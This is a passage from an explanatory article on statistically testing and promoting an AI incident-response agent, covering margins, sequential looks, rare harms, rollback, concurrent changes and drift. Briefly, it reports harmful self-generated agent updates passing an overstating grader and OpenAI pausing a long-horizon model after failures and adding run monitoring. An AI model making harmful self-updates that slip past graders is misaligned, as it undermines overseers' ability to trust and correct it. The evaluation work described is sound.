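In the last row, the agent passes although it is almost certainly worse than the engineers. Passing it can be sensible if it saves them enough time. At 600 incidents a month, a 3-point loss means 18 more failures, and the company can't determine from statistics alone whether the time saved is worth that. It has to decide before it sees the results, because almost any agent can pass if the company can widen the margin afterwards.

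Small accepted losses can also add up. If each new version of the agent is allowed to be 3 points worse than the one before, five updates could pass every test and still leave the agent 15 points worse than the original. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that change their own prompts, memory or tools. It proposes comparing every new version with one fixed reference version. Replacing the reference would require a separate test with its own declared tolerance, so the total loss could not exceed the sum of the approved tolerances. The company avoids the problem more simply by comparing the agent with its engineers at every stage, which works as long as the engineers' performance doesn't decline.

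### How many incidents a promotion needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two groups whose success rates are near *p*, a test at the 5% level needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

cases in each group. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. For 3 points around 80%, this gives 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.0009, or about 2,800. The company would need the same number for an 80% chance of passing a 3-point margin with an agent that is exactly as good as its engineers. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many.

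With an even split, the company would collect 2,800 incidents per group in a little under five months. With a 5% canary, the agent would handle only 60 incidents a month. Its group would need about 1,470 incidents rather than 2,800, because the comparison group would be much larger, but that would still take two years. The test would take even longer if the company assigned whole teams.

### Looking at the results more than once

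Few companies would run a test for five months without looking at the results, and each look is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. If five looks were independent tests at the 5% level, at least one would give a false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure is lower, about 14%, because the company's later looks include the data from its earlier ones. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports false-alarm rates above 8% for two looks and above 11% for four. With a 3-point margin, an agent that is exactly 3 points worse would pass a single look 2.5% of the time, but at least one of five looks about 7% of the time.

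Group-sequential limits correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each look. The company fixes the number of looks, K, and ends the test early only if the estimate is enough standard errors from zero or from the margin. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes the two classic versions. Pocock's limit is the same number of standard errors, *c*, at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's limit at look *k* is *c* × √(K/k), with a different *c*, so it is very strict at first and ends close to the ordinary 1.96.

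Correcting for repeated looks at the data can require only a few more patients, as in a trial about when to start dialysis. The protocol in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* plans three looks. O'Brien and Fleming's method lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.15% at the first look, 1.81% at the second and 4.37% at the third. To keep the same chance of finding an effect, the trial needs 560 patients instead of 546.

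Confidence sequences go further and allow a look after every case. An ordinary 95% interval C_t promises, for any one sample size *t* chosen in advance, that

P(τ is in C_t) ≥ 95%.

A confidence sequence promises that

P(τ is in C_t at every *t*) ≥ 95%.

The company could therefore watch the interval continuously and stop at any time, for any reason (*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 2022). The interval has to be wider to allow this. Most confidence sequences stay valid indefinitely, which is more than a company with a deadline needs. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) proposes intervals that are valid at every case between a chosen first look and a chosen end, and are narrower as a result.

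This table compares the options for the company's test, with the first look after a fifth of the planned cases. The last column gives the cases needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting 3 points around 80%:

| Plan | Limit at the first look (standard errors) | Limit at the end (standard errors) | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look at the end | – | 1.96 | 2,800 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56 | 2.04 | 2,880 |
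| Five looks, Pocock | 2.41 | 2.41 | 3,440 |
| Continuous looks to a fixed end, strict at first | 5.01 | 2.24 | 2,950 |
| Continuous looks with no fixed end | 3.4 | 3.0 | about 4,500 |

The company can often stop before it reaches these numbers. If the true difference is 3 points, the O'Brien–Fleming plan uses about 2,300 cases per group on average, fewer than a single analysis at the end would need.

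Mathis and Waudby-Smith simulated an experiment with six treatments and 1,500 cases. In one run, their method separated the two best treatments after about 800 cases, while a confidence sequence with no fixed end never separated them. In other simulations, checking results continuously ended tests sooner on average, but group-sequential limits detected a real difference slightly more often. The guarantee is approximate and needs a reasonably large first batch. For skewed simulated data, about 100 cases were enough, so 576 should be plenty for an outcome as common as the company's.

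The O'Brien–Fleming plan suits a promotion decision because it makes early promotion hard. The company's agent would have to be 7.8 points better than the engineers to pass the 3-point margin at the first look, but could be up to 0.8 points worse and still pass at the last. The company might choose less strict early limits for stopping the agent, since an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a premature promotion.

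Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't necessarily prevent the false positives that come from checking results repeatedly. In simulations of two intensive-care trials, *Adaptive designs in critical care trials* found that the false positive rate was well above 5% when a rule based on the probability that a treatment works allowed more than one early look at the data.

### Promotion on good results exaggerates the effect

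Suppose the agent has no effect at all and the company's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. If the company promotes the agent whenever the estimate is positive, it does so half the time. The estimates that lead to promotion average

2 × √(2/π) ≈ +1.6 points.

The company ran each test correctly, and the estimates are unbiased before selection, but the rule keeps only those that came out high by chance. If 20 changes with no effect went through this gate, about 10 would pass, and their reported gains would add up to 16 points.

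A stricter gate lets through fewer useless agents, but it inflates the estimated effects of those that pass even more. If the true effect is +2 points and the company requires a significant improvement, only estimates above 3.9 points pass. About 17% of estimates do, and they average +5.0. Stopping at an early look exaggerates the effect further. At the company's first look, an O'Brien–Fleming test for any difference would stop the trial only if the estimate were about 10.8 points or more, so a true effect of 3 points would appear at least three and a half times as large if the trial stopped then.

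The exaggeration can also mislead the company about the next stage. If an agent with no effect passes with an estimate of +1.6, its next estimate will be zero on average. The wider permission or larger share will then seem to have done damage, even if the company changed only one thing at a time. The company can avoid this by using the first estimate only for the decision and measuring the effect again on later incidents. It should also report the stages that the agent failed, because reporting only the successful ones would make the results look too good.

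### Harms too rare to compare

Some harms are too rare for a comparison of averages. Suppose the agent makes *n* independent decisions and none causes an outage. If the true rate were *r*, the chance of seeing no outage would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% limit of about

r = 3/n.

If 1,000 decisions cause no outage, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, and a single outage would raise that limit to about 0.47%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 decisions without an outage. That would take more than four years if the agent made one restart in each of its 600 monthly incidents.

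The number of independent decisions can be much smaller than the number of logged actions. If the agent restarts one failing service 40 times in a night, those restarts provide little evidence about other services. The count must also include only decisions in which the harm was possible. If 100 of the 1,000 restarts involved payment services, the limit for interrupted payments is 3% rather than 0.3%. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that run networks and online services, recommends reporting rare events relative to the amount of exposure, with a conservative interval, and never as zero risk.

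The company's harm limit works differently because it only counts outages. If engineers cause an outage in 1 of every 1,000 incidents, an equally careful agent would reach the limit of seven outages in 2,880 incidents about 3% of the time. Checking the count after every incident doesn't raise this probability, because a running total never falls. But the limit isn't very sensitive, since an agent that caused outages at twice the engineers' rate would reach it only about 36% of the time.

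A limit measured under one set of permissions doesn't apply to a wider set, just as good results from recommending restarts don't apply to performing them. Suppose a tenth of the agent's future actions are rollbacks and 5% of those cause an outage. Rollbacks alone would then cause outages in 0.5% of all actions, more than the limit the company had established for restarts. Bilal and colleagues similarly caution that results from tests in which agents administered Linux machines or repaired faults in confined environments don't justify letting the same agents act broadly in production.

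### From canary to commitment

Lonkar's proposal, called Evidence-Governed Evolution, combines many of these ideas into a procedure with four states. It concerns an agent's changes to itself, but a company could use it for changes that people make too:

| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Candidate | The organisation freezes the new version so that nobody, including the agent, can alter it |
| Audit-passed | The version has passed tests on fresh cases and all mandatory checks |
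| Canary | The version does live work with limited traffic, permissions or workload |
| Committed | The version has met the canary's pre-declared criteria and becomes the standard one |

To pass the audit, the new version must improve at least one main objective by a meaningful amount and stay within a declared margin on every protected capability. A confidence limit, not just the estimate, must meet each threshold. Mandatory checks, such as limits on data access, are separate, so a high score can't make up for failing one. If the version changes during the canary, it must start again as a new candidate, because the audit didn't test the changed version.

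Lonkar also corrects for an automatic grader that overstates improvement. The organisation re-grades a separate sample with a trusted procedure, estimates the overstatement, and subtracts an upper limit for it. In a simulation, harmful updates lowered the true score by 10 points, but the grader overstated their effect by 25. The rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns without the correction and in none of 3,000 with it, which puts the upper limit on that rate near 0.1%. But when the overstatement estimated from the re-graded sample was only 5 points, the corrected rule accepted harmful updates in every campaign.

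These results cover only the statistical part of the audit. Lonkar didn't test a real agent, and the simulation doesn't include a canary, so we don't know whether the four states would prevent harm in practice. The procedure also needs a lot of data. In an illustrative plan with a 10-point gap between the true effect and the threshold, the first update needs about 85,000 scored cases for each measure and the hundredth needs about 232,000, but the company has only 14,400 eligible incidents a year. The numbers are so high partly because Lonkar uses worst-case bounds and reserves part of the error allowance for an unlimited series of later updates. A company that planned only five promotions could use far fewer cases.

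### Testing the way back

A rollback trigger is useful only if the company can restore the agent's previous version. This may require the agent's old memory, tools and settings as well as its prompt, and Lonkar recommends practising it in advance. Even a perfect restoration doesn't undo the agent's effects on customers and records. Customers who lost a payment during a restart have still lost it, and the company may need to contact them or correct its records. The company should identify actions it can't reverse before it lets the agent take them.

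Bilal and colleagues propose a test of whether a system notices a bad change and recovers. In their example, an agent changes the rules for which traffic may pass through a simulated network. The testers run 40 canaries and secretly break 20 of them. They set the allowed tools, the length of the canary and a 60-second deadline for recovery. Then they measure how often the system reverses harmful changes and healthy ones, whether it completes each reversal, and how long recovery takes.

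The numbers in the example are illustrative. If the system reverses 18 of the 20 harmful changes and 2 of the 20 healthy ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 10%. The overall rollback rate of 50% is not informative by itself, because it depends on how many changes the testers broke. Twenty harmful cases are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between 68% and 99%.

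Even when detection is good, most rollbacks can be unnecessary. Suppose 5 of every 100 real changes are harmful. A system with the rates above would correctly reverse 4 or 5 of them and wrongly reverse 9 or 10 healthy ones, so about two-thirds of its rollbacks would be mistakes. The company might accept this if a rollback takes a minute, but engineers who see many needless rollbacks may start to ignore or disable the trigger.

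### Emergencies

Engineers can reasonably object to waiting for a monthly review of the data while customers are losing service. They may also face a danger that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. A company that made them wait for a statistically significant result would be exposing customers to further harm to improve its statistics.

Automatic monitoring partly addresses this objection. Lindon and colleagues describe two canary tests at Netflix that gave a new version of its software to randomly chosen users and checked the results continuously. One test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped videos from playing, and the other took 65 seconds to detect slower starts. The researchers estimate that the earlier method, designed for checking results only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more. But these are two selected successes at a company with an enormous number of events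 per second. The invented company's main outcome takes a day to measure, so it would have to monitor something it can measure sooner, such as the error rate of each service that the agent restarts.

For everything else, the company can declare an emergency rule in advance that lets any on-call engineer stop the agent immediately, for any reason, without statistical evidence. The engineer or the software then logs the time, the reason, what the engineer knew and which incidents were open. The company can later use the log to check whether engineers stopped the agent because of real danger or because they disliked it. The emergency rule only lets engineers reduce the agent's exposure, and widening it again requires the ordinary promotion rule.

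The company must keep incidents from before and during the stop in their assigned groups, as it does with other overridden incidents. Otherwise, an agent that had to be stopped every month could still have an excellent record. The company should also keep assigning incidents at random during the stop, even if engineers handle all of them, so that it can still compare the groups.

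## Other changes made during the rollout

During a five-month test of its agent, the invented company may buy new monitoring software, change the on-call rota or replace an unreliable database. A change like this is a concurrent intervention if it could affect the outcome the company is measuring. Unlike gradual drift, it happens on a specific date and somebody usually decides to make it, so the company has a chance to plan for it.

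### The agent and a new alerting system

Suppose the company introduces its agent in the same month as a new alerting system that notices faults sooner. It measures the average time from the start of a fault until customers have their service back. These would be the results under each combination:

| | Old alerting | New alerting |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 60 min | 50 min |
| Agent | 54 min | 47 min |

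The agent saves 6 minutes with the old alerting and 3 with the new. The company sees only two of the four figures, 60 minutes before the change and 47 after it, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the agent's saving as 13 minutes.

The agent's effect shrinks because the two changes partly do the same job. For example, the new alerts may name the failing service, which the agent would otherwise have found faster than an engineer. Statisticians call this an interaction. In minutes, it is

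(47 − 50) − (54 − 60) = +3.

The agent would save 6 minutes on its own and the new alerting would save 10, but together they save 13 rather than 16, so there is no single correct way to divide the saving between them. If the company counts the agent first, the agent gets 6 minutes and the alerting 7, but if it counts the alerting first, the agent gets 3 and the alerting 10. A company that intends to keep the alerting should use 3 minutes as the agent's saving, because that is what it would lose by withdrawing the agent.

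### Which changes bias a randomised comparison

Now suppose the company assigns incidents to the agent or to engineers at random. What it measures depends on which group has the new alerting:

| Who has the new alerting | Agent's incidents | Engineers' incidents | Apparent saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 54 min | 60 min | 6 |
| Both groups | 47 min | 50 min | 3 |
| Only the agent's group | 47 min | 60 min | 13 |
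| Only the engineers' group | 54 min | 50 min | −4 |

A change that reaches both groups equally doesn't bias the comparison, but it limits where the result applies. The 3-minute result is correct for a company with the new alerting but too low for one without it. If the company adds the alerting halfway through the test, it will measure about 4.5 minutes, an average over the periods before and after the change.

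This holds only if the agent's share of incidents stays the same. If the share rises after the alerting improves, the agent looks better than it is, for the same reason that shifting shares distorted the comparison under Thompson sampling. Comparing the groups within each period and then averaging the differences avoids the error.

A change that reaches only one group biases the estimate of the agent's effect. Random assignment can't prevent this, because the difference arises after the groups are assigned. A change that the agent needs in order to work, such as the software that lets it restart a service, is an exception because it is part of the treatment. Engineers could also use the new alerting, as they could the map of services, so either both groups or neither should have it.

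Changes made because of the rollout are harder to classify. Engineers may need training in how to stop the agent, and the company will keep providing it, so the training is part of the treatment. But the head of operations may also discuss the agent's incidents with the teams every week until the trial ends. If that attention makes people work faster, part of the measured benefit will disappear when the meetings stop. The company could hold the same meetings about the comparison group's incidents, or measure the effect again after the meetings end.

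Monitoring the agent more closely than the engineers can make it look worse by comparison. Suppose 8% of restarts cause a minor fault in a neighbouring service, whether the agent or an engineer makes them. If ordinary monitoring detects half of these faults and the agent's special monitoring detects all of them, the agent will appear to cause a fault in 8% of its restarts and the engineers in 4% of theirs.

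OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes several such changes made together. During limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its existing evaluations had missed, and it paused access. Before restoring limited access, it built new evaluations, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more visibility and control. Combining these changes is reasonable when the aim is to prevent harm, but a before-and-after count of failures couldn't show which change had helped. The new monitoring might also find failures that would previously have gone unnoticed.

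### Active support at Penda Health

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied a rollout in which the treatment deliberately included active support. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, introduced AI Consult, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult checks a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but still make every decision, so the assistant is a copilot rather than an AI agent.

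Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered almost 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult.

For the first month, clinicians had only some initial training. From March 2025, Penda added coaching by colleagues and tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved. It told clinicians how they compared with others and gave recognition to those who used the assistant well. The reductions in errors, relative to clinicians without the assistant, were:

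| Type of error | First month (95% confidence interval) | With active support (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

Random assignment supports comparisons between clinicians within each column, but not between the columns. During the first month, Penda rewrote the assistant's prompts, adjusted when it raised alerts and fixed slow responses. Clinicians also had more practice by March. These changes may have contributed to the larger effects in the second period, which Korom and colleagues take as evidence for active support.

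It's also unclear how much the effects grew. If we treat the two periods as independent, the published intervals give a p-value of about 0.07 for the increase in the effect on treatment and 0.18 for diagnosis. Only the increase for history-taking is significant at the 5% level, and the effect on investigations shrank slightly.

Other data suggest that clinicians did start to act on the alerts. AI Consult also ran in shadow mode for the comparison group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others.

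The main result is therefore the combined effect of AI Consult and Penda's support, and a clinic that bought only the software might see less benefit. Penda could have separated the two effects by coaching a random half of the clinicians in each group, using the alerts recorded in shadow mode to coach those without AI Consult.

There were fewer errors in the records, but no measurable benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the assistant said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors judged quality from written records, and clinicians with the assistant wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. But one clinician reported a "ripple effect" on the notes of colleagues without the assistant, which would make the measured difference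 too small.

### Assigning two changes at random

The invented company could use a factorial design, randomizing its agent and its new alerting separately, as it did with models and instructions. Alerting acts before an incident is open, so the company can't randomize it by incident. It could instead give the new alerting to 30 of its 60 services, chosen at random, and then randomly assign incidents on all 60 services to the agent or to engineers.

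New alerting may also open incidents that nobody would otherwise have noticed, and these are probably milder than average. Comparing incidents under the old and new alerting would then mix the effect of a real improvement with the effect of milder cases. The comparison between the agent and the engineers is still fair within each type of alerting, because the company assigns incidents after they open.

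Detecting an interaction takes far more data than detecting an average effect. Suppose recovery times have a standard deviation of 30 minutes, the four groups are equally large and incidents are independent. The company would need about 1,400 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the agent's average effect of 4.5 minutes, but about 12,500 for the 3-minute interaction. With the same number of incidents, the interaction's margin of error is twice that of the average effect, because the interaction is the difference between two effects that are each estimated from half of the incidents.

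Levy and colleagues ran Narya's experiments at the same time because running them one after another would have taken too long. Most were independent, but some prediction rules were correlated, so related warnings could affect the same machine. If one experiment compares actions *a* and *b* and a related one compares *c* and *d*, Narya needs results for all four pairs: *a* with *c*, *a* with *d*, *b* with *c* and *b* with *d*. Hashing the machine's ID with each experiment's name should produce all four, because a machine's group in one experiment doesn't determine its group in the other.

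When a machine can't receive both actions, Narya follows its fixed order of priority. If the two rank equally, it keeps the older action, because the later warning is often a side effect of the earlier problem.

These conflicts affect an experiment's results. Suppose *a* causes 0.4 fewer interruptions per machine than *b*, but half the machines also get *c*, which overrides both. Those machines show no difference between *a* and *b*, so the measured effect is only 0.2. If Microsoft later stops using *c*, the measured effect will double although *a* and *b* haven't changed.

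### Separating joint changes in a controlled test

An organisation that has made several changes at once can sometimes separate their effects in a later test. *Co-Sight Harness* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents at the telecommunications company ZTE, one of which turns requirements into technical designs in more than 200 steps. ZTE kept the same model but changed how the software controlled each step, supplied background knowledge and evaluated the work. On 120 test cases, the share completed without human help rose from 50% to 100%, and the average time fell from 440 to 159 minutes.

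Wang and colleagues say that this comparison can't identify what each change contributed, because ZTE made them together. They therefore ran a separate experiment with 120 cases, repeating every version 13 times with the same model, settings and component versions. These were the completion rates:

| | Old knowledge supply | New knowledge supply |
|---|---|---|
| Old controls | 50% | 60% |
| New controls | 75% | 90% |

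Here the new controls add 25 points with the old knowledge supply and 30 with the new, so the changes seem to reinforce each other. But this 5-point interaction has a margin of error of about 16 points if we treat each version's 120 cases as an independent sample. The true margin is probably smaller because every version ran on the same cases.

The two changes also improved different things. The F1 score combines how much of the expected content an answer includes with how much of the answer is relevant. The new knowledge supply alone raised this score from 0.27 to 0.52, while the new controls alone raised it to just 0.33. A company that measured only completion would have undervalued the knowledge supply.

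A version with a longer prompt and more retries used as much computation as the full system but completed only 60% of cases. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the full system's 90% completion rate.

The size of each contribution is less certain. Adding the new knowledge supply to the new controls raised completion by 15 points, but in a second experiment, removing retrieval from the full system lowered it by only 4 points. The two experiments used different cases and divided the system into slightly different components.

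### A mandate that reached everyone at once

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced a "2×" mandate to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. In April 2026, active developers submitted an average of 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

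That figure doesn't show what the AI tools contributed. The company introduced Claude Code, an AI coding agent, around the time of the mandate, and developers of AI models released three major new versions over the following months. The mandate applied to everyone from the same date, so there was no comparison group. Output might have risen because of the target, the tools or any other company-wide change, and more data from the same company wouldn't separate their effects.

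However, developers started using AI at different times, so he and his colleagues could compare each developer's change in output with that of coworkers in the same month. This removes the effect of any pressure that everyone felt equally. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Only about 12% of extra output appeared when a developer started using AI. The rest comes from an association between output and accumulated use, which could arise partly because productive developers use AI more.

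The estimate also depends on the method. He and colleagues estimated an average step change of 42% in their basic model and 22% after adjusting for each calendar month. Two methods that never use existing AI users as a comparison gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The evidence favours a real increase, but its size is uncertain.

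Developers also chose their own starting dates. An eager developer might have started using AI and splitting work into smaller requests in the same month. He et al. found little sign of splitting, since the median request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. They also found that extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. The comparison group wasn't entirely free of AI either, since 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the tools had submitted at least one request that the company labelled as AI-written.

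The rollout also changed how the company reviewed code. The share of requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. He and colleagues count process changes caused by AI adoption as part of its effect. This makes sense if the company couldn't have handled the extra requests without those changes. But their monthly adjustment removes any benefit of automated review that was equal for developers who used AI and those who didn't.

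### Change logs, freezes and separate dates

The invented company should keep a log of every change that could affect its outcome, with the date, the reason and the groups that the change reached. It can then estimate the agent's effect separately before and after each change, but these estimates quickly become imprecise as changes accumulate. In the planned promotion test, with 2,880 incidents per group, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. Five changes would divide the test into six periods, and if these were equally long, the estimate for each would have a margin of about 5 points. The log would also miss any changes that nobody thought worth recording.

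The company could instead freeze other changes until the test ends. That would make the result easier to interpret, but the company can't postpone urgent security fixes for five months. Postponed changes may also arrive together when the freeze ends, just as the company widens the agent's permissions. It is often more practical to allow only changes that reach both groups on the same day, with exceptions for emergencies.

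Separate starting dates help when the company introduces changes team by team, but the order matters. If every team gets the agent first and the new alerting a month later, average recovery time falls from 60 minutes to 54 and then to 47. The company learns that the agent saves 6 minutes with the old alerting, but not that it saves only 3 with the new alerting, because no team has the new alerting without the agent.

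If the company drew a separate random order of teams for each change, some teams would get the alerting first. With only 12 teams, the two orders could still be similar by chance, so the company should choose at random among schedules in which several teams get the alerting first and several get the other change first.

### Outcomes that the agent couldn't affect

A company can look for changes it missed by measuring an outcome the agent couldn't have influenced, called a negative control. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) presents negative controls as a way to detect and adjust for bias, including confounding by unmeasured causes.

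Suppose the agent starts working only after an alert, so it can't affect how long a fault goes unnoticed. If faults go unnoticed for 10 minutes in the agent's group and 20 minutes in the comparison group, something else must differ between the groups. The company might then discover that somebody installed the new alerting only for the agent's group.

In this example, subtracting the 10-minute difference from the apparent saving of 13 minutes gives the correct effect of 3 minutes with the new alerting, because each minute of earlier detection brings the engineers' recovery forward by a minute. Usually, a change affects the negative control and the main outcome by different amounts, so subtracting the difference in the negative control from the difference in the main outcome can leave some bias or add more.

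Choosing a negative control can be difficult because the agent may indirectly affect incidents it isn't allowed to handle. For example, it may free engineers to resolve payment incidents faster. If the company used payment incidents as the negative control, it would then mistake a real benefit for bias.

Many negative controls give a better picture of the remaining bias. *Evaluating the impact of instrumental variables in propensity score models* (2024) compares the drugs dabigatran and warfarin using 49 outcomes that the choice between them presumably doesn't affect. If the study were free of bias, the 49 estimates would scatter around no effect. A consistent shift in one direction would suggest remaining bias.

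He et al. ran a similar check using dates. They tried to estimate the effects of the three model releases, then repeated the analysis for August 2025, when there was no release. The made-up release appeared to reduce output by 21%, while the real ones appeared to change it by −12%, −19% and +85%. They concluded that the method was picking up other changes over time, so they didn't treat any of the four figures as the effect of a model.

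The researchers also checked whether AI-written code needed more repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-written request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other requests. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, which defects shouldn't cause. The similar increases suggest that these developers were busier, not that the AI-written code was worse.

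This check can catch only a bias that affects both fixes and features. If AI tools were more likely than people to describe the same work as a fix, the number of fixes would rise without a matching rise in features. Similarly, measuring the time before an alert could show that the company's agent group had better alerting, but not that it had more engineers on call.

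## Drift in the agent, the work and the comparison group

Drift is change over time in the agent, the work, the people or the measurement. The invented company knows the day it installed its new alerting system, but other changes happen without anyone deciding to make them. Drift does the most damage once the agent handles nearly everything and the company starts judging the agent against past results.

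Suppose a company's incidents took 60 minutes on average in the last month before it introduced the agent. Six months later, the agent's incidents take 48 minutes, a fall of 20%. But the company left a randomly chosen share of incidents with its engineers, and the average for those incidents fell by 12% over the same period, to 52.8 minutes. The agent therefore saves 4.8 minutes, not 12, which is 9% of the time engineers now need. The other 7.2 minutes came from changes that affected both groups, such as more reliable hardware.

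### Projecting the old trend

A company without a comparison group can try an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before the agent and compares it with later results. The usual model is

Y_t = a + b·t + c·D_t + d·D_t·(t − T) + error.

Y_t is the average resolution time in month *t*, and *b* is the monthly trend before the agent starts in month *T*. D_t is 0 before month *T* and 1 from then on. The agent's estimated effect in month *t* is c + d·(t − T), where *c* is the immediate jump and *d* is the change in slope.

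If resolution time had fallen by a minute a month for a year, reaching 60 minutes, continuing that trend would give 54 minutes six months later. The agent's estimated effect would then be a reduction of 6 minutes. That is much closer to 4.8 than the before-and-after figure of 12, but still too high, because the engineers began to improve slightly faster after the agent arrived, a change that could be detected only from the engineers' incidents.

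The method assumes that the old trend would have continued without the agent. That assumption fails if the easy improvements were running out, if something else changed in the same month, or if managers brought in the agent after a few unusually bad months that would have passed anyway. Even if the trend is straight, the projection is rough. If monthly averages scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, a line fitted to a year of data has a margin of error of about 4.5 minutes when projected six months ahead and 11 minutes when projected two years ahead.

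### What a holdback costs

A holdback is a randomly chosen share of work that stays without the agent after the rollout has widened. The software still draws at random for each incident, but sends perhaps 95% to the agent. With 14,400 eligible incidents a year and success rates near 80%, the company could choose among these sizes:

| Holdback | Incidents without the agent per year | Margin of error after a year | Extra failures per year if the agent is 5 points better |
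|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 144 | 6.6 points | 7 |
| 5% | 720 | 3.0 points | 36 |
| 10% | 1,440 | 2.2 points | 72 |
| 50% | 7,200 | 1.3 points | 360 |

The last column shows the ethical drawback of a holdback. Once it is clear that the agent helps, the company is knowingly giving the held-back group worse service. But the holdback can also warn the company if the benefit disappears. If an update made the agent 5 points worse than the engineers and nobody noticed for six months, about 340 more incidents would fail. A 5% holdback would be slow to reveal the change, though, because three months of data have a margin of error of about 6 points.

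The company can limit any harm the holdback does to customers by leaving out services where a failure would be dangerous, and by shrinking the holdback when the agent is stable and enlarging it after a major update. If the evidence is clearly against the agent, continuing the measurement harms the 95% of customers outside the holdback, so the company should withdraw the agent rather than wait for a more precise estimate.

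A holdback corrects for drift that affects both groups equally, but not for drift that changes the agent's effect or the comparison group itself.

### The agent changes

A supplier may replace the model, an engineer may edit the prompt, or a tool may start returning results in a new format. Many agents also store reports on past incidents and read them when a similar one arrives, so their behaviour can change without anyone editing anything. To detect such changes, the company can break a test system in the same ways every week and compare the agent's scores.

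Comparing versions of an agent requires many repetitions, as Odmark and colleagues found with their agent for Kubernetes. Its score on the same fault, on a scale of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of 10 to 16 points. Stored reports seemed to raise the score on one fault by 41 points when each version was run three times, but the gain disappeared with 40 runs per version.

Odmark and colleagues wanted to know whether such an agent gets better as its reports accumulate. They got a misleading 19% gain by comparing incidents where the agent had found a relevant report with incidents where it hadn't. An agent mostly finds a relevant report when it has solved a similar incident before, so it was probably better at those incidents anyway.

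In the controlled test, software called agent-breakage injected three kinds of fault and ran the agent on each kind 20 times with past reports and 20 times without. In the runs without reports, the search produced only random matches, and a filter discarded them all before the agent could read them. The agent scored 20 points for noticing the fault, 30 for naming its cause, 30 for fixing it and 20 for causing no new problems.

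Odmark and colleagues hypothesized that scores would keep rising as reports accumulated. They also wrote down in advance how they would act on the result. They would continue as planned if they saw significant gains on two of the three faults, do a limited release if they saw a gain on one, and invest in something else if they saw no overall gain.

Reports raised the score by 5.8 points when a stored credential was missing a key. The gain of 9.1 points on a processor limit wasn't statistically significant, and a repeat with 40 runs per version found a loss of 3.1 points. On a misconfigured health check, the score fell by 3.2 points, which also wasn't significant.

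To imitate a growing memory, Odmark and colleagues limited the search to the 5 nearest reports, the 15 nearest or all of them. Across three faults, the average effects were −1.0, +1.9 and +3.9 points, none significant. The gain on the missing key appeared at every memory size, so it is probably real. On the processor fault, most of the retrieved reports were about memory limits, and they think the agent copied the wrong remedy. That is plausible, but the losses on this fault were also too small to distinguish from chance. The experiments used one agent on a single cluster, so they can't show whether memory helps agents in general. But they give the company a reason to test its agent's memory separately, even if the company has pinned the model.

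### The mix of cases changes

Suppose the agent is 4 points better than the engineers on simple incidents and 6 points worse on complex ones. If 70% of incidents are simple, its average effect is +1 point. If the company then fixes the causes of its most common simple faults, and half of the remaining incidents are complex, the average effect falls to −1 point, even though the agent handles each kind of incident as well as before.

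A holdback would measure this change correctly but wouldn't explain it. To look for the cause, the company can check whether the share of each kind of incident has shifted, using labels from the alert, not the agent. It can also recalculate the overall result using the current results for each kind of incident and the old mix. If that still gives +1 point, the work has changed and the agent hasn't.

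### People learn, relax or lose practice

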